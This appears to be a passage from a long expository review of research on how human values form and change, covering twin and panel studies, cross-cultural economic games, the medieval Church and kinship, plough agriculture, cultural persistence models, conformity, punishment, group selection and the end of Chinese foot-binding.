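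Averages can hide large changes in a few people. Support for legalising marijuana in the United States rose from about 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% less than ten years later. The answers in such surveys could reflect either many people shifting a little or a few people switching sides completely, according to *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2026).

There is some evidence that young people change more. Kiley and Vaisey found that for several questions, including whether most people can be trusted, the signs of lasting change disappeared after age 30. But for most questions that showed any lasting change, they found no consistent difference by age, and for eight of them older people changed more. *Socialized to (Dis)trust?* reports that in the Netherlands, trust in politics still shifts among secondary-school students but has settled among adults.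 Events can also affect the young more. Keskintürk (2025), in *Generational Imprints*, found that after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, young white Americans changed their attitudes to the police more than older ones did.

A disposition that has settled by 18 could come from genes as easily as from early learning. These surveys cannot separate the two, but changes between generations can. In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. Genes do not change that fast, so if adults seldom change their minds, many younger Americans must have learned something different while growing up. They need not have learned to value something new for its own sake, since people can also stop supporting such a law because they stop believing false things about other races.

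### Which versions of the hypothesis survive

The idea that parents pass on their own values by praise, punishment and example has the weakest support. There is fairly good evidence that this happens with authoritarianism, some political attitudes, and religion during childhood. But researchers have found little evidence of it for most of the personal values they have measured.

Rigoli and Lennon's framework doesn't depend on parents, because people can also learn from friends, teachers and stories. But it needs to explain why two children whose parents reward and punish the same things end up so different. Genes may affect how strongly each child reacts to a scolding or a smile, so that the same upbringing teaches them different things. Twin studies would mostly count this as heritability. Byrnes could similarly argue that some people inherit a stronger wish for approval than others. Both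 explanations fit the data, but neither theory predicted the figures in advance.

The results are harder to reconcile with the theory of Leibo and colleagues, which attributes differences between adults of one culture mostly to their memories. Identical twins raised apart have different memories, yet they resemble each other in how much they value achievement. The theory could allow genes to affect which experiences people seek out and remember, but that again raises the question of whether it can work without reward.

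A society may teach its members roughly what to value, mostly while they are young, with genes and personal experience then determining how far each person departs from the average. These studies challenge this version of cultural influence less than the others, but twin studies do not support it either, because they do not show where the average comes from.

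## Why societies differ: institutions, history and tradition

People who live under different institutions often have different values, so institutions might explain a society's average values. Markets, for example, may teach people to treat strangers fairly, or people who already did so may have found it easier to set up markets. Something else, such as fertile land, could have encouraged both. People may also treat strangers fairly because it is good for business, without valuing fairness itself.

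Researchers cannot assign markets or churches to societies at random, so they look for comparisons that rule out some of these explanations. Some comparisons do this much better than others.

### Sharing a day's wage

Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, ran economic games with 2,148 people in 15 populations. At one extreme were the Hadza, who bought none of their food. At the other were wage earners in Missouri and in Accra, the capital of Ghana, who bought all of it. Players divided a day's local wage without knowing who the other players were. There were three games:

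- Dictator game: the first player decides how to divide the money, and the second gets whatever the first offers.
- Ultimatum game: the second player decides in advance which offers to accept. If the actual offer is not one of them, both players get nothing.
- Third-party punishment game: a third player, who has half as much money as the first two are dividing, can spend a fifth of it to fine the first player three times that amount. If the first player keeps $90 out of $100, the third can spend $10 to take $30 away.

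Someone who cared only about money would offer nothing in the dictator game. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money in the least generous population to 47% in the most generous. They ranged from 25% to 51% in the ultimatum game and from 20% to 43% in the third-party punishment game.

People offered more in communities that bought more of their food. For every 20 percentage points more of their calories that communities bought, offers were about 2 to 3.4 points higher. In the dictator game, this implies a difference of about 13 points between the Tsimane, who bought 7% of their calories, and the Sanquianga of Colombia, who bought 82%. But two populations in New Guinea, the Au and the Sursurunga, made fairly generous offers while buying little of their food, so markets are not the only influence on offers.

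Christians and Muslims also offered 6 to 10 points more than other participants in the dictator and ultimatum games. This difference disappeared when Henrich and colleagues controlled for continent. Few participants had another religion or no religion, so the comparison depended heavily on where those few lived.

Punishment was more common in larger communities. Henrich and colleagues estimate that people in a community of 50 would most often accept any offer, even of nothing, while people in a community of 5,000 would most often punish any offer of less than half. They argue that this is because in a small community everyone soon hears who is unfair and can refuse to help them, while larger communities need people willing to punish strangers.

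A critic could say that the games measure how familiar people are with dealing in cash. Someone who pays strangers every day may see the game as a business deal and apply the usual rule of fair dealing. A forager who always shares his meat has to guess which rule applies, and may keep most of the money. Henrich and colleagues reply that differences in how well participants understood the games had no measurable effect on what they did. But people who understood a game could still have interpreted it differently. Henrich and colleagues largely accept the critic's explanation, because they designed the games to measure norms for dealing with strangers, not a general concern for fairness.

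They also argue that people have internalised these norms. In the dictator game, nobody can punish a low offer, yet people still made higher offers in communities with more trade. In the other two games, the link between trade and offers stayed the same when the researchers accounted for how much each population punished. This makes fear of punishment an unlikely explanation, though participants could still have been imagining someone's approval.

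The study is evidence against the idea that people are fair to strangers only because of instincts that evolved for living among relatives and friends. Those instincts alone would not easily explain why offers varied so much, or why they varied with trade. But the study can't show whether trade made people fair or fairness made trade possible.

### The medieval Church and the family

In most farming societies, people once depended on their relatives for land, work and protection. They often lived in clans or large households and married their cousins. In about 500 CE, the Western Church, which later became the Roman Catholic Church, began to change this in Europe. It banned marriage between relatives, eventually including sixth cousins, and ended polygamy and legal adoption. It encouraged people to choose their own spouses and often required couples to set up their own homes. By 1500, small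 independent families were normal in much of Europe.

Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues argue in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019) that this changed what Europeans valued. Life in a clan rewards loyalty and obedience to elders. People who could no longer rely on a clan had to cooperate with strangers, and gradually became more individualistic, more trusting of outsiders and less obedient. Henrich, one of Schulz's co-authors, extends the argument to economic history in *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020). He thinks this new outlook helped unrelated people form voluntary associations, and that these associations made large impersonal markets possible. Another co-author, Jonathan Beauchamp, said in *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) that weaker family ties are not "better", because close families also provide a financial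 safety net.

Countries whose populations had spent more years under the medieval Western Church tended to score higher on a scale combining 17 measures of individualism and fairness to strangers (a correlation of 0.63). One measure was how many New York parking tickets a country's United Nations diplomats left unpaid while they had immunity. The correlation was much weaker for the Eastern Church, which never banned cousin marriage as broadly. This fits the theory because it suggests the marriage rules mattered more than Christianity in general.

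Countries differ in many other ways, so comparisons within one country are more convincing. In Italian provinces where cousin marriage was twice as common, people donated about 8 fewer bags of blood per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with an average of 28. Fewer than 30% of people used cheques, which require trust in banks and strangers, in the provinces with the most cousin marriage, compared with more than 60% where it hardly occurred. These differences mostly persisted after Schulz and colleagues accounted for education and, for cheques, also income and wealth. But when they compared regions within European countries, cousin marriage did not reliably predict individualism, a trait central to the theory.

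### When countries are not independent

Countries that are neighbours or share a history tend to be alike in many ways, and ignoring this can make a result look far more certain than it is. Much of Latin America, for example, got its Church and many of its family customs from Spain. Counting each country there as a separate test of the theory would count the same history many times.

Suppose a study covers 100 countries, in 10 groups of 10. The countries in each group have the same religious history, and everything else that affects their values correlates at 0.5 within the group. The true standard error is then √(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 2.3, times the one calculated by assuming that the countries are independent. A result that seemed to be three standard errors from zero would be only 1.3 away, which could easily be chance.

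Schulz and colleagues used a method that widens the margin of error for countries that are near each other or have a common ancestry, and their results generally held. Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, tested the first step of the argument, that the Church weakened kinship, using a family tree of languages to account for shared history. Before this adjustment, each century under the Western Church was associated with kinship institutions that were 0.23 standard deviations weaker. The adjustment reduced the difference to 0.06 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.10).

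The language tree was crude because it was based on words for only 40 concepts, and adjusting for it may also remove some of the Church's real influence. If the Church changed families across a whole group of related languages, the adjustment would attribute part of that change to common ancestry. The true figure could therefore be higher than 0.06, but the original estimate now looks too high.

Passmore and Watts also question whether the Church's marriage rules came before small families. Schulz's measure of exposure to the Church counts only the years in which rulers enforced those rules, and rulers may have enforced them more readily where families were already small. Monogamy was probably common in Europe long before Christianity. Schulz and colleagues accept that they cannot establish the cause beyond doubt without a natural experiment.

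The timing of changes in medieval cities gives some further evidence. *Kin Networks and Institutional Development* (Schulz, 2020) compared cities that had come under the Church's influence at different times. It found that each additional century under the Church made a city 12.2 percentage points more likely to be a commune, or self-governing town, according to *A Comment on "Kin Networks and Institutional Development"* (Degroot, Gobbi and colleagues, 2024). This makes it harder to attribute the correlation to fixed differences between places. But a commune is an institution, and its citizens could have governed themselves without valuing independence more than their neighbours did.

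### Women and the plough

Soil is a better starting point for a causal argument than the Church, because people's attitudes can't have determined which crops would grow where their ancestors lived. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that attitudes to women depend partly on how people used to farm. Where they farmed with hoes and digging sticks, women did much of the fieldwork. Ploughing takes more strength, so men did more of it and women worked mainly at home. People then came to see this division of work as right.

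*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) found that descendants of people who farmed with ploughs now hold less equal views of gender roles, and that fewer of the women have jobs, run businesses or take part in politics. The pattern appeared between countries, between districts within countries, and between ethnic groups within districts.

Societies that already wanted women at home might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues used the fact that ploughing helps with some crops much more than others. They predicted plough use from how well the local soil and climate suited each kind of crop, and found that predicted use also went with less equal attitudes. This rules out the idea that the attitudes came first, but the land could still have affected women in other ways. For example, places that are good for growing wheat may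 also have had denser populations or stronger states.

The plough long ago stopped determining who could do most jobs. If people had supported this division of labour only because it produced better harvests, their descendants who work in offices would have no reason to keep supporting it. This resembles the devaluation test, applied to a whole society instead of a rat. But the old attitudes could also survive because employers, laws and neighbours still penalise women who go against them.

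### What the children of migrants inherit

Researchers can separate the effects of inherited values from those of institutions by studying the children of migrants. Suppose two women grow up in Chicago, one with parents from a region that farmed with ploughs and the other with parents from a region that farmed with hoes. They live under the same laws and can apply to the same employers. If women like these still differ in their attitudes to gender, American institutions are unlikely to be the reason, and the difference probably comes from something their families brought with them.

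Alesina and colleagues found such a difference among children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Schulz and colleagues found similar effects among adults born in Europe to immigrant parents. Those whose mothers came from countries with stronger kinship institutions were more obedient, less individualistic and less trusting. The pattern held when the researchers excluded nearly all people of European descent, so kinship seems to matter independently of the Church. It also held when they compared people whose families came from the same country but belonged to different ethnic groups.

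These effects are small. A difference of one standard deviation in the strength of kinship institutions was associated with a difference of 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations in people's answers. Even the largest effect accounts for about 1.4% (0.12²) of the variation between individuals, so the finding is compatible with twin studies in which parents have little influence on how their children differ. National averages vary much less than individuals do, so effects this small could still explain a noticeable part of the difference between two countries.

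Migrants are not a random sample of their home countries, and employers may treat people differently because of their names or religion. Many migrants live near others from the same place, who may still enforce its norms. Families pass on genes as well as customs, and Schulz and colleagues don't rule out a genetic contribution. They think culture is the main explanation because the differences seem to have arisen within a few centuries and appear even within small regions.

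### Two Germanies

East Germany's institutions changed quickly while most people stayed where they were. East Germans lived under communism until shortly before reunification in 1990, when they came under West German law. In a 2007 study, Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans were still more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people who were ill, old or unemployed. Economic circumstances explained only part of this difference. It was greater among older people, who had spent longer under communism. It was also shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would take one or two generations to disappear.

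The comparison is imperfect because the two regions already differed before the war, and millions of people, including many who disliked communism, left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. These facts could explain why East and West Germans disagreed in 1990, but they don't as easily explain why East Germans then moved towards Western views. That shift is some of the best evidence that institutions affect what people want from the state.

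It is weaker evidence about what people ultimately value. An East German may support state pensions because she expects private ones to fail. If they turn out to work, she may change her mind about state pensions while valuing security in old age as much as before.

### When tradition lasts

Some values last for centuries, while others disappear in a generation. One study found that hostility to Jews persisted in German towns for 600 years, though less so in towns open to trade. By contrast, the Puritans who settled Providence Island in the Caribbean in the early seventeenth century soon abandoned their traditional values for slavery and privateering. In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Giuliano and Nunn (2021) think that the stability of the environment explains some of this variation, because what worked for people's grandparents will probably work for them too if their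 environment is much the same.

They illustrate this with a model in which the right action for the current environment is worth β and the wrong one costs β. "Traditionalists" copy a random member of the previous generation. Everyone else pays a cost κ to find out which action is right, so their payoff is β − κ. In each generation there is a probability Δ that the environment is drawn afresh, after which an old action is as likely to be wrong as right. If x is the share of traditionalists, their average payoff is

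β(1 − x)(1 − Δ) / (1 − x(1 − Δ))

Copying works less well as traditionalists become more common, because more of them copy people who were themselves copying something outdated. The population settles at the point where both groups do equally well:

x = (κ/β − Δ) / ((κ/β)(1 − Δ))

Suppose the effort of finding out the right action uses up half the benefit of taking it. If the environment has a 10% chance of changing in each generation, 89% of people in the model will be traditionalists. At 30% the share falls to 57%, and at 50% it reaches zero. The model is about means rather than values, because the benefits of an action never depend on what people have learned to want. But it suggests how respect for tradition could spread as a value in its own right, since people who have it do well in a stable environment.

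To test the idea, Giuliano and Nunn estimated the climate of each 20-year generation from the year 500 to 1900. In the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values, those whose ancestors had lived with a less stable climate said tradition mattered less to them. Customs such as polygamy and cousin marriage had also persisted less in their countries. In the United States, children of immigrants with such ancestors were less likely to marry within their own group or speak its language at home. Indigenous Americans with such ancestors were also less likely to speak their traditional language.

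Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in a replication also called *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, found 26 coding mistakes, mostly places where the data or code did not match the article's description. For example, the data recorded Native American children under five as not speaking an Indigenous language, although the 1990 and 2000 censuses did not collect language data for children that young. After Bertoli and colleagues corrected the mistakes they could, 9 of the 17 main estimates were no longer distinguishable from zero.

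Giuliano and Nunn (2024), in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, reply that their tables are correct and that their conclusions hold under the proposed changes. One major dispute is whether to include people to whom the census assigned no metropolitan area. Bertoli and colleagues leave them out because the study is supposed to compare people living in the same place. Giuliano and Nunn object that this removes rural America, where many Indigenous people live. In one of their tests, it cuts the number of Indigenous groups from 77 to 22. They acknowledge that some of the estimates for Indigenous languages then become much weaker.

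Both sides have a point, because a small sample can hide a real effect and people scattered across rural America don't live in the same place. Giuliano and Nunn also tried a better solution, treating the rural part of each state as a separate place. The main estimates for the languages that immigrants' descendants speak at home remained clear. All four estimates for marriage were still in the predicted direction, but only one was significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence that unstable climates weaken tradition is therefore fairly good for language and weaker for marriage.

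### How values have moved since 1981

Many social scientists expected countries' values to become more alike as the world grew richer and more connected. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that economic development leads people to value obedience to the group less and self-expression and personal freedom more. If so, the values of poorer countries should come to resemble those of rich Western ones as their incomes rise.

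Between 1981 and 2022, the survey's interviewers visited 76 countries at least twice and questioned more than 400,000 people there. Of the 40 questions about values that they asked every time, 27 produced answers that became more different between countries. The gap grew most on tolerance and personal freedom. Variation between countries rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Australia and Pakistan are an example of how countries moved apart:

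| | Australia, first survey | Australia, latest survey | Pakistan, first survey | Pakistan, latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who call obedience important in a child | 39% | 18% | 32% | 49% |
| How justifiable divorce is, from 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Inglehart was partly right, because countries with similar incomes have had similar values throughout this period. But higher incomes have not had the same effect on values everywhere. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The values of neighbouring countries have become more alike, and countries with similar religions tend to have similar values.

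The divergence may have slowed. Among 33 countries with data for each decade, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but did not move reliably further apart in the 2010s. The survey's eighth round, scheduled for 2024 to 2026, should help show whether the divergence has continued. Because each round samples different people, the survey can't directly show how much of the change comes from people changing their minds and how much from younger generations replacing older ones.

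The share of Australians who wanted children to learn obedience fell by more than half in about four decades. Their ancestors' churches and use of the plough can't explain the timing of that change. History may help explain why growing wealth changed values more in Canada than in Hong Kong, but so might recent politics, including Hong Kong's transfer from British to Chinese rule in 1997.

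## Why some values spread and others die out

In recent decades, support for obedience in children has fallen in Australia and risen in Pakistan. Researchers have four main explanations for such changes. People may copy what is common or admired. They may punish anyone who deviates from norms, while groups with useful norms outcompete other groups. They may reshape what they learn into something easier to remember or more emotionally striking. Or values may change at random. All four could be true of one society, but they lead to different predictions about which values will spread.

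### Copying the majority

In Boyd and Richerson's model of conformist bias, or disproportionate copying of the majority, each learner observes three people chosen at random. If all three hold a value, she adopts it, and if none do, she doesn't. If two hold it, copying one of the three at random would lead her to adopt it with probability 2/3. A conformist adopts it with probability (2 + D)/3, where D is the strength of her bias, from 0 to 1. If only one holds it, a conformist adopts it with probability (1 − D)/3.

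Let p be the share of the population that holds the value. The probability that all three people hold it is p³, that exactly two do is 3p²(1 − p), and that exactly one does is 3p(1 − p)². The share among the learners is therefore

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)(2 + D)/3 + 3p(1 − p)²(1 − D)/3

which simplifies to

p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last bracket is positive when more than half the population holds the value and negative when less than half does. With D = 0.3, a value held by 60% rises to 61.4% in one round of learning, and one held by 40% falls to 38.6%. The value that started at 60% passes 90% after 13 rounds.

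Conformity can therefore explain why neighbouring groups stay different, but not how a new value gets started, because every new value starts in the minority. It would need some other advantage, such as an admired early follower or a content bias that makes people like it for what it is. If B is the strength of the content bias, the formula becomes

p′ = p + p(1 − p)[D(2p − 1) + B]

and a very rare value spreads only if B is greater than D. With D = 0.3 and B = 0.1, the value dies out unless more than a third of people already hold it.

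The best-known experiments on conformity don't test this model. In the 1950s Solomon Asch found that people often gave an obviously wrong answer after everyone else in the room had given it, but someone who copied one person at random would also have agreed with a unanimous group. A strict test has to check whether, for example, more than 70% of learners copy a 70% majority.

Tests of conformist bias, the tendency to copy a majority more often than its share of the group would predict, have had mixed results. Charles Efferson and colleagues (2008) had people choose between two technologies after seeing only how many others had chosen each. Some showed the bias, while the rest ignored the majority. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas (2009) found no conformist bias, and Nicolas Claidière and colleagues (2012) found only weak or proportional copying in an everyday setting. Michael Muthukrishna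 and colleagues (2016) found that most of their participants did show the bias, and more so when there were more options. Many people therefore seem to copy the majority disproportionately on some tasks. But in most of these tasks the majority's choice was a clue to the right answer, so the results show little about whether people adopt the majority's goals.

### Punishment can maintain almost any norm

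In 1992 Boyd and Richerson published *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Its most important result is that punishment can sustain any norm, even a harmful one. Suppose a village of 50 people has a norm of fasting that lowers each person's well-being by 10 units and benefits nobody. Each villager who catches someone eating makes that person lose 1 unit. Someone who eats while the other 49 enforce the fast gains 10 units and loses 49, so nobody eats. Eating leaves a person better off only if fewer than 10 others still enforce the fast.

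Punishing people who break a fast takes time and may provoke them, so each villager would rather leave it to the others. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Boyd and Richerson's solution is that villagers also punish those who fail to punish. As long as nearly everyone fasts, there is hardly anyone to punish, so enforcement is only a small burden. This works whether or not the norm benefits the village, so punishment can maintain a harmful custom as easily as a helpful one.

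The result may apply to fewer norms than it seems to. A villager either fasts or doesn't, but many norms are matters of degree, such as how much a groom's family should give the bride's. Minhua Yan, Sarah Mathew and Boyd argued in 2023 that social pressure alone cannot keep such norms where they are. Suppose a family that gives x less than usual gains 0.1x but loses x² from the community's disapproval. Its best choice is to give 0.05 less. Once every family does this, the usual gift is 0.05 smaller, and each family again does best by giving 0.05 less than usual. Even a weak preference can therefore move the norm a long way, so the content of such norms should be less arbitrary than Boyd and Richerson's result suggests. A community could prevent this by punishing even the smallest shortfall heavily, but people rarely do.

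Some norms also last without punishment. Derung farmers in the village of Dizhengdang, in southwestern China, share the harvest from jointly farmed land equally between households, while some other Derung villages share it equally between workers. If one household sends three workers and another sends one, a harvest of 400 kilograms gives each household 200 under the first rule, but 300 and 100 under the second. The household with three workers therefore has a reason to object to Dizhengdang's rule. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition* that the farmers kept to the rule because they wanted to do what they had always done.

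Yan and colleagues consider several reasons why people might want to follow a familiar rule. Doing so saves haggling, shows that they are reliable partners, and spares them from having to think about it. People may also find following norms rewarding in itself. Only this last reason would mean that the farmers valued following the rule for its own sake.

### Competition between groups

If punishment can maintain almost any norm, it can't by itself explain why so many norms help the groups that have them. Boyd, Richerson and others think competition between groups explains this, through a process called cultural group selection. Groups whose norms make them cooperate win wars, attract migrants and inspire imitators, so their norms spread.

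Cultural group selection works only if groups stay different even though people move between them. Children may help keep them different. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* reports that by middle childhood, children quickly work out how generous people are in an unfamiliar setting and behave in the same way. If migrants' children do this too, a group can take in many newcomers and keep its norms. But the children in the experiment adjusted their behaviour only in that setting, which suggests that they had learned what people do there rather than come to value generosity more or less.

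Group selection also takes a long time. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how often groups broke up and others replaced them. At those rates, a helpful norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread. Norms spread faster when groups copy successful neighbours than when they replace defeated ones, but a neighbour must already have the better norm.

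Other researchers point to conflicts within groups. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017) propose that rules reflect how well each competing party can enforce what suits it. On this view, a rule can benefit a whole group because most members want the benefit and are strong enough to insist on it. Research on the Orma, herders in Kenya, fits this view. In *Changing Social Norms*, Ensminger and Knight studied changes in Orma norms about common property, marriage payments and marrying outside one's clan. They concluded that the norms changed through bargaining and that unequal bargaining power was the main source of change.

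In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) argues that models of copying start from a false premise. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, Cofnas thinks that majority coalitions have controlled human bands since at least the early Middle Palaeolithic, imposing norms by force to deliberately promote the common good. If so, cooperative norms didn't need wars between groups to spread. But nobody can observe how Palaeolithic bands made rules, and Boehm's evidence about more recent foragers shows only that it could have happened this way.

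Norms imposed through power do not always benefit the group. Noblit and Hadfield (2023) modelled how punishment within a society can replace one norm with another. A key condition was that some people could punish more effectively than others. The new norm benefited the group only under assumptions that they call highly restrictive. These theories are also better at explaining which norms people obey than what they value. The Orma who lost a bargain may have followed the new norm while still resenting it, although their children might have grown up thinking it right.

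### Rules about enforcing rules

A metanorm is a norm about how to enforce other norms. For example, people may agree that it is all right to gossip about a man who cheats but not to hit him. In Boyd and Richerson's model, punishment maintains a norm only if people also have a metanorm of objecting to those who don't punish.

The Turkana, herders in Kenya, appear to have metanorms of this kind. They have no police or central government, but hundreds of men will join a dangerous cattle raid, and the community fines or beats men who run away. In Mathew (2017), Turkana participants judged how people behaved in short stories about enforcing norms. They disapproved of people who failed to punish, people who punished too harshly or unjustly, and offenders who retaliated against a fair punishment. They considered a punishment fair if the community had agreed on it and the right group of people carried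 it out.

In *Normative Infrastructure Supports Within-Group Adaptation Among the Turkana*, Hadfield, Mathew and Mwangi (2024) used similar stories with 202 people to study how the Turkana decide what is acceptable. They argue that competition between groups cannot explain rapid changes within a group, because it can act only on differences that already exist between groups. They propose that over thousands of years this competition favoured good metanorms as well as good norms. A group whose metanorms are stable but leave room for new rules could adapt within a lifetime, without being conquered by a better-organised neighbour.

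Rachel Kendal ran the research fund that supported this project and edited a journal issue about its results. In the Royal Society's *Diversifying cultural evolution research* (2025), she says that what seems to be the same study shows that groups can adapt to new situations through voluntary enforcement, without a central legal authority. In response to the stories, the Turkana say what they would approve of, which may differ from what they do when the offender is a cousin. Research on one society also cannot show that groups with better metanorms outcompeted others. But the proposal does solve the main weakness of group selection as an explanation of recent changes in values, which is that it is too slow.

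### How minds reshape what they copy

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that models of copying assume people copy accurately. In his view, a learner sees or hears only part of an idea and reconstructs the rest. Because human minds are alike, different learners tend to make similar changes, and an idea gradually turns into a version that people find easy to remember or believe, which Sperber calls an attractor. If each retelling of an elaborate rule removed a fifth of the remaining difference between it and its simplest version, only about 11% of the original difference would be left after ten retellings (0.8¹⁰). Groups that had never met could therefore end up with the same rule, even if nobody preferred it.

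Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, watched rules change in an experiment with 1,348 people. Working in pairs, participants repeatedly chose spaces in a virtual car park, with both partners choosing at the same time. They paid a very high price if they chose the same space and got a discount if they chose different spaces of the same colour. Each participant had first learned one of three strategies from earlier players. In the fairest strategy, partners used the two cheapest spaces of one colour and took turns having the cheaper one.

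When partners had learned different strategies and could not discuss them during the task, some settled on a simpler one in which the same person always got the better space. They dropped the turn-taking that had made the strategy fair. When such partners could talk halfway through, they mostly kept the complicated strategies. A fair practice can therefore die out because it is hard to coordinate, even if people value fairness as much as before.

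Emotions can also make some rules more attractive than others. Shaun Nichols tested this in *On the Genealogy of Norms* (2002), using a book of manners for boys that Erasmus published in 1530. Coders judged which of its rules were still part of good manners and which forbade something disgusting. The rules against disgusting acts were more likely to have survived. Most people today would still object to someone who ignored Erasmus's advice to turn away from people before spitting, but hardly anyone knows his rule about laying a napkin over the left shoulder or arm. Nichols suggests that disgust makes a rule easier to remember and more compelling, and so more likely to pass to the next generation.

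The rules may have caused some of the disgust. The sociologist Norbert Elias, who studied the same kind of manuals, thought stricter manners gradually made Europeans more easily disgusted. Nichols tried to avoid this problem by focusing on things that disgust people in many cultures, such as bodily fluids. But bodily fluids also spread disease, so rules about them may have lasted because they were useful. A rule about napkins would have disappeared anyway once people stopped wearing them on the shoulder.

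Cofnas objects more generally that a feeling is not a norm. Many evolutionary psychologists trace the incest taboo to an innate lack of sexual interest in people one grew up with. But the taboo covers siblings who grew up apart, and it applies to everybody's behaviour, not just one's own. Someone who finds olives revolting doesn't usually want to ban them. Nichols's theory is less vulnerable to this objection because it concerns which rules last, not where they come from.

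### When nothing selects the values

Biologists use "drift" for random changes in how common a gene is, which have the largest effects in small populations. Culture can drift in the same sense. If ten villagers hold different views and each newcomer who replaces one of them copies a villager at random, one view will eventually take over by luck. A view held by three of the ten at the start has a 30% chance of taking over.

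The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2024 that rich societies have a more serious problem, which he also calls cultural drift. For most of history, people lived in thousands of small cultures, many of them close to famine or war. Cultures whose values led to too few children or to lost battles soon disappeared. Today wealth and peace protect cultures from the consequences of bad values. There are also fewer separate cultures to select among, because educated people around the world increasingly share the same values. Activists change those values quickly. Companies still go bankrupt, so business methods keep improving, but no similar process corrects the values that companies and their customers share.

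In a simple model, weaker selection leaves values further from what would best help the culture survive. Suppose random changes typically move a value by one unit each generation, and selection then removes part of that distance. If selection removes half of the existing distance each generation, the typical distance settles at 1/√(1 − 0.5²), or about 1.2 units. If it removes only 2%, the typical distance settles at 1/√(1 − 0.98²), or about 5 units.

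Hanson's main example is the birth rate, which is now too low in more than half of the world's countries to replace the population. He thinks shared values that favor long education, late marriage and intensive parenting cause this, and that insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, may predominate in the future.

Countries' values have mostly moved further apart since 1981, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's idea of a single world culture. He could reply that birth rates have fallen in countries that disagree about almost everything else. But random changes would raise birth rates in some places and lower them in others. A fall nearly everywhere looks more like a response to something those countries share, such as contraception, longer schooling or lower child mortality.

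Old values may also have been less well adapted than Hanson supposes. In *Sick Societies* (1992), the anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected many examples of harmful customs in small societies. If competition between groups took 500 to 1,000 years to spread one helpful norm, it can't have removed harmful ones quickly either. Hadfield and colleagues' work on metanorms suggests that people can also correct values themselves, by noticing that a norm is hurting them and changing it.

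"Maladaptive" in this argument means bad for a culture's survival, and a value can be maladaptive in that sense and still be good. Someone who values women's education doesn't have to change her mind when she learns that it lowers the birth rate. Hanson could reply that if she also wants her grandchildren's society to value women's education, she has a reason to care whether that society will exist.

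### How a minority can change a norm

Conformity and punishment both predict that an established norm will resist change, but norms do sometimes collapse quickly. A threshold model can explain both. Suppose that people meet at random and lose c whenever they follow a different norm from the person they meet. A new norm brings b to anyone who follows it. If a share q of the population has already switched, switching pays when

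b − c(1 − q) > −cq

or q > (1 − b/c)/2. If the new norm's benefit is half the cost of a mismatch, people will start to switch voluntarily once 25% have done so. If it is a fifth of that cost, the threshold is 40%, and if there is no benefit, it is 50%.

Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) tested how large a determined minority must be to change a group's convention. In ten online groups of 20 to 30 people, participants met in pairs and earned money if they typed the same name for a picture of a face. Each group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added people who always used a different one. These people got the rest of the group to switch when they made up about 25% of it or more, but failed when they made up less.

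Pure conformity would have made the groups easier to convert. If everyone else copies according to Boyd and Richerson's formula, people who never change their minds will eventually win over the whole population if their share exceeds D/(8 + D). That is less than 4% with D = 0.3, and only 11% with the strongest possible bias (D = 1). The threshold is low because stubborn people keep attracting a few followers without ever switching themselves. The participants in the experiment probably held out longer because they lost money when their names didn't match. They also had no reason to prefer either name, so the 25% figure may not apply to norms that people care about.

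James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) ran an experiment in which a choice that had suited most members of a group gradually became worse for them than the alternative, but anyone who switched alone was penalized for not matching the others. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the old choice. Many groups kept it long after most members would have gained from a change. This happened even when members set the penalties themselves, because they set them too high. Most groups did switch when the researchers helped members reach a common understanding of the benefits. The Saudi men who learned how many others supported women working responded in a similar way.

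### Foot-binding

For centuries, many Chinese families broke and tightly bound the feet of young girls, often leaving them in pain and unable to walk far. The custom began as an elite fashion and spread to ordinary families. Reformers condemned it for a long time with little effect, but around the start of the twentieth century it disappeared from much of China within about a generation.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that footbinding in China had been a convention of the marriage market. Families bound their daughters' feet because suitors' families expected it, so a family that stopped alone put its daughter's marriage at risk. Reformers solved this by founding associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Because the members of an association all switched together, they could stop without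 first persuading most of the country.

Mackie's account explains both why foot-binding lasted so long and why it ended suddenly. Bound feet often became infected, so disgust and sympathy should have counted against the custom from the beginning, but for centuries they did not end it. Competition between groups may have had some influence, because reformers complained that foot-binding made China look weak beside foreign powers. In that case, the society would have changed by comparing itself with its rivals, which is much faster than one group replacing another.

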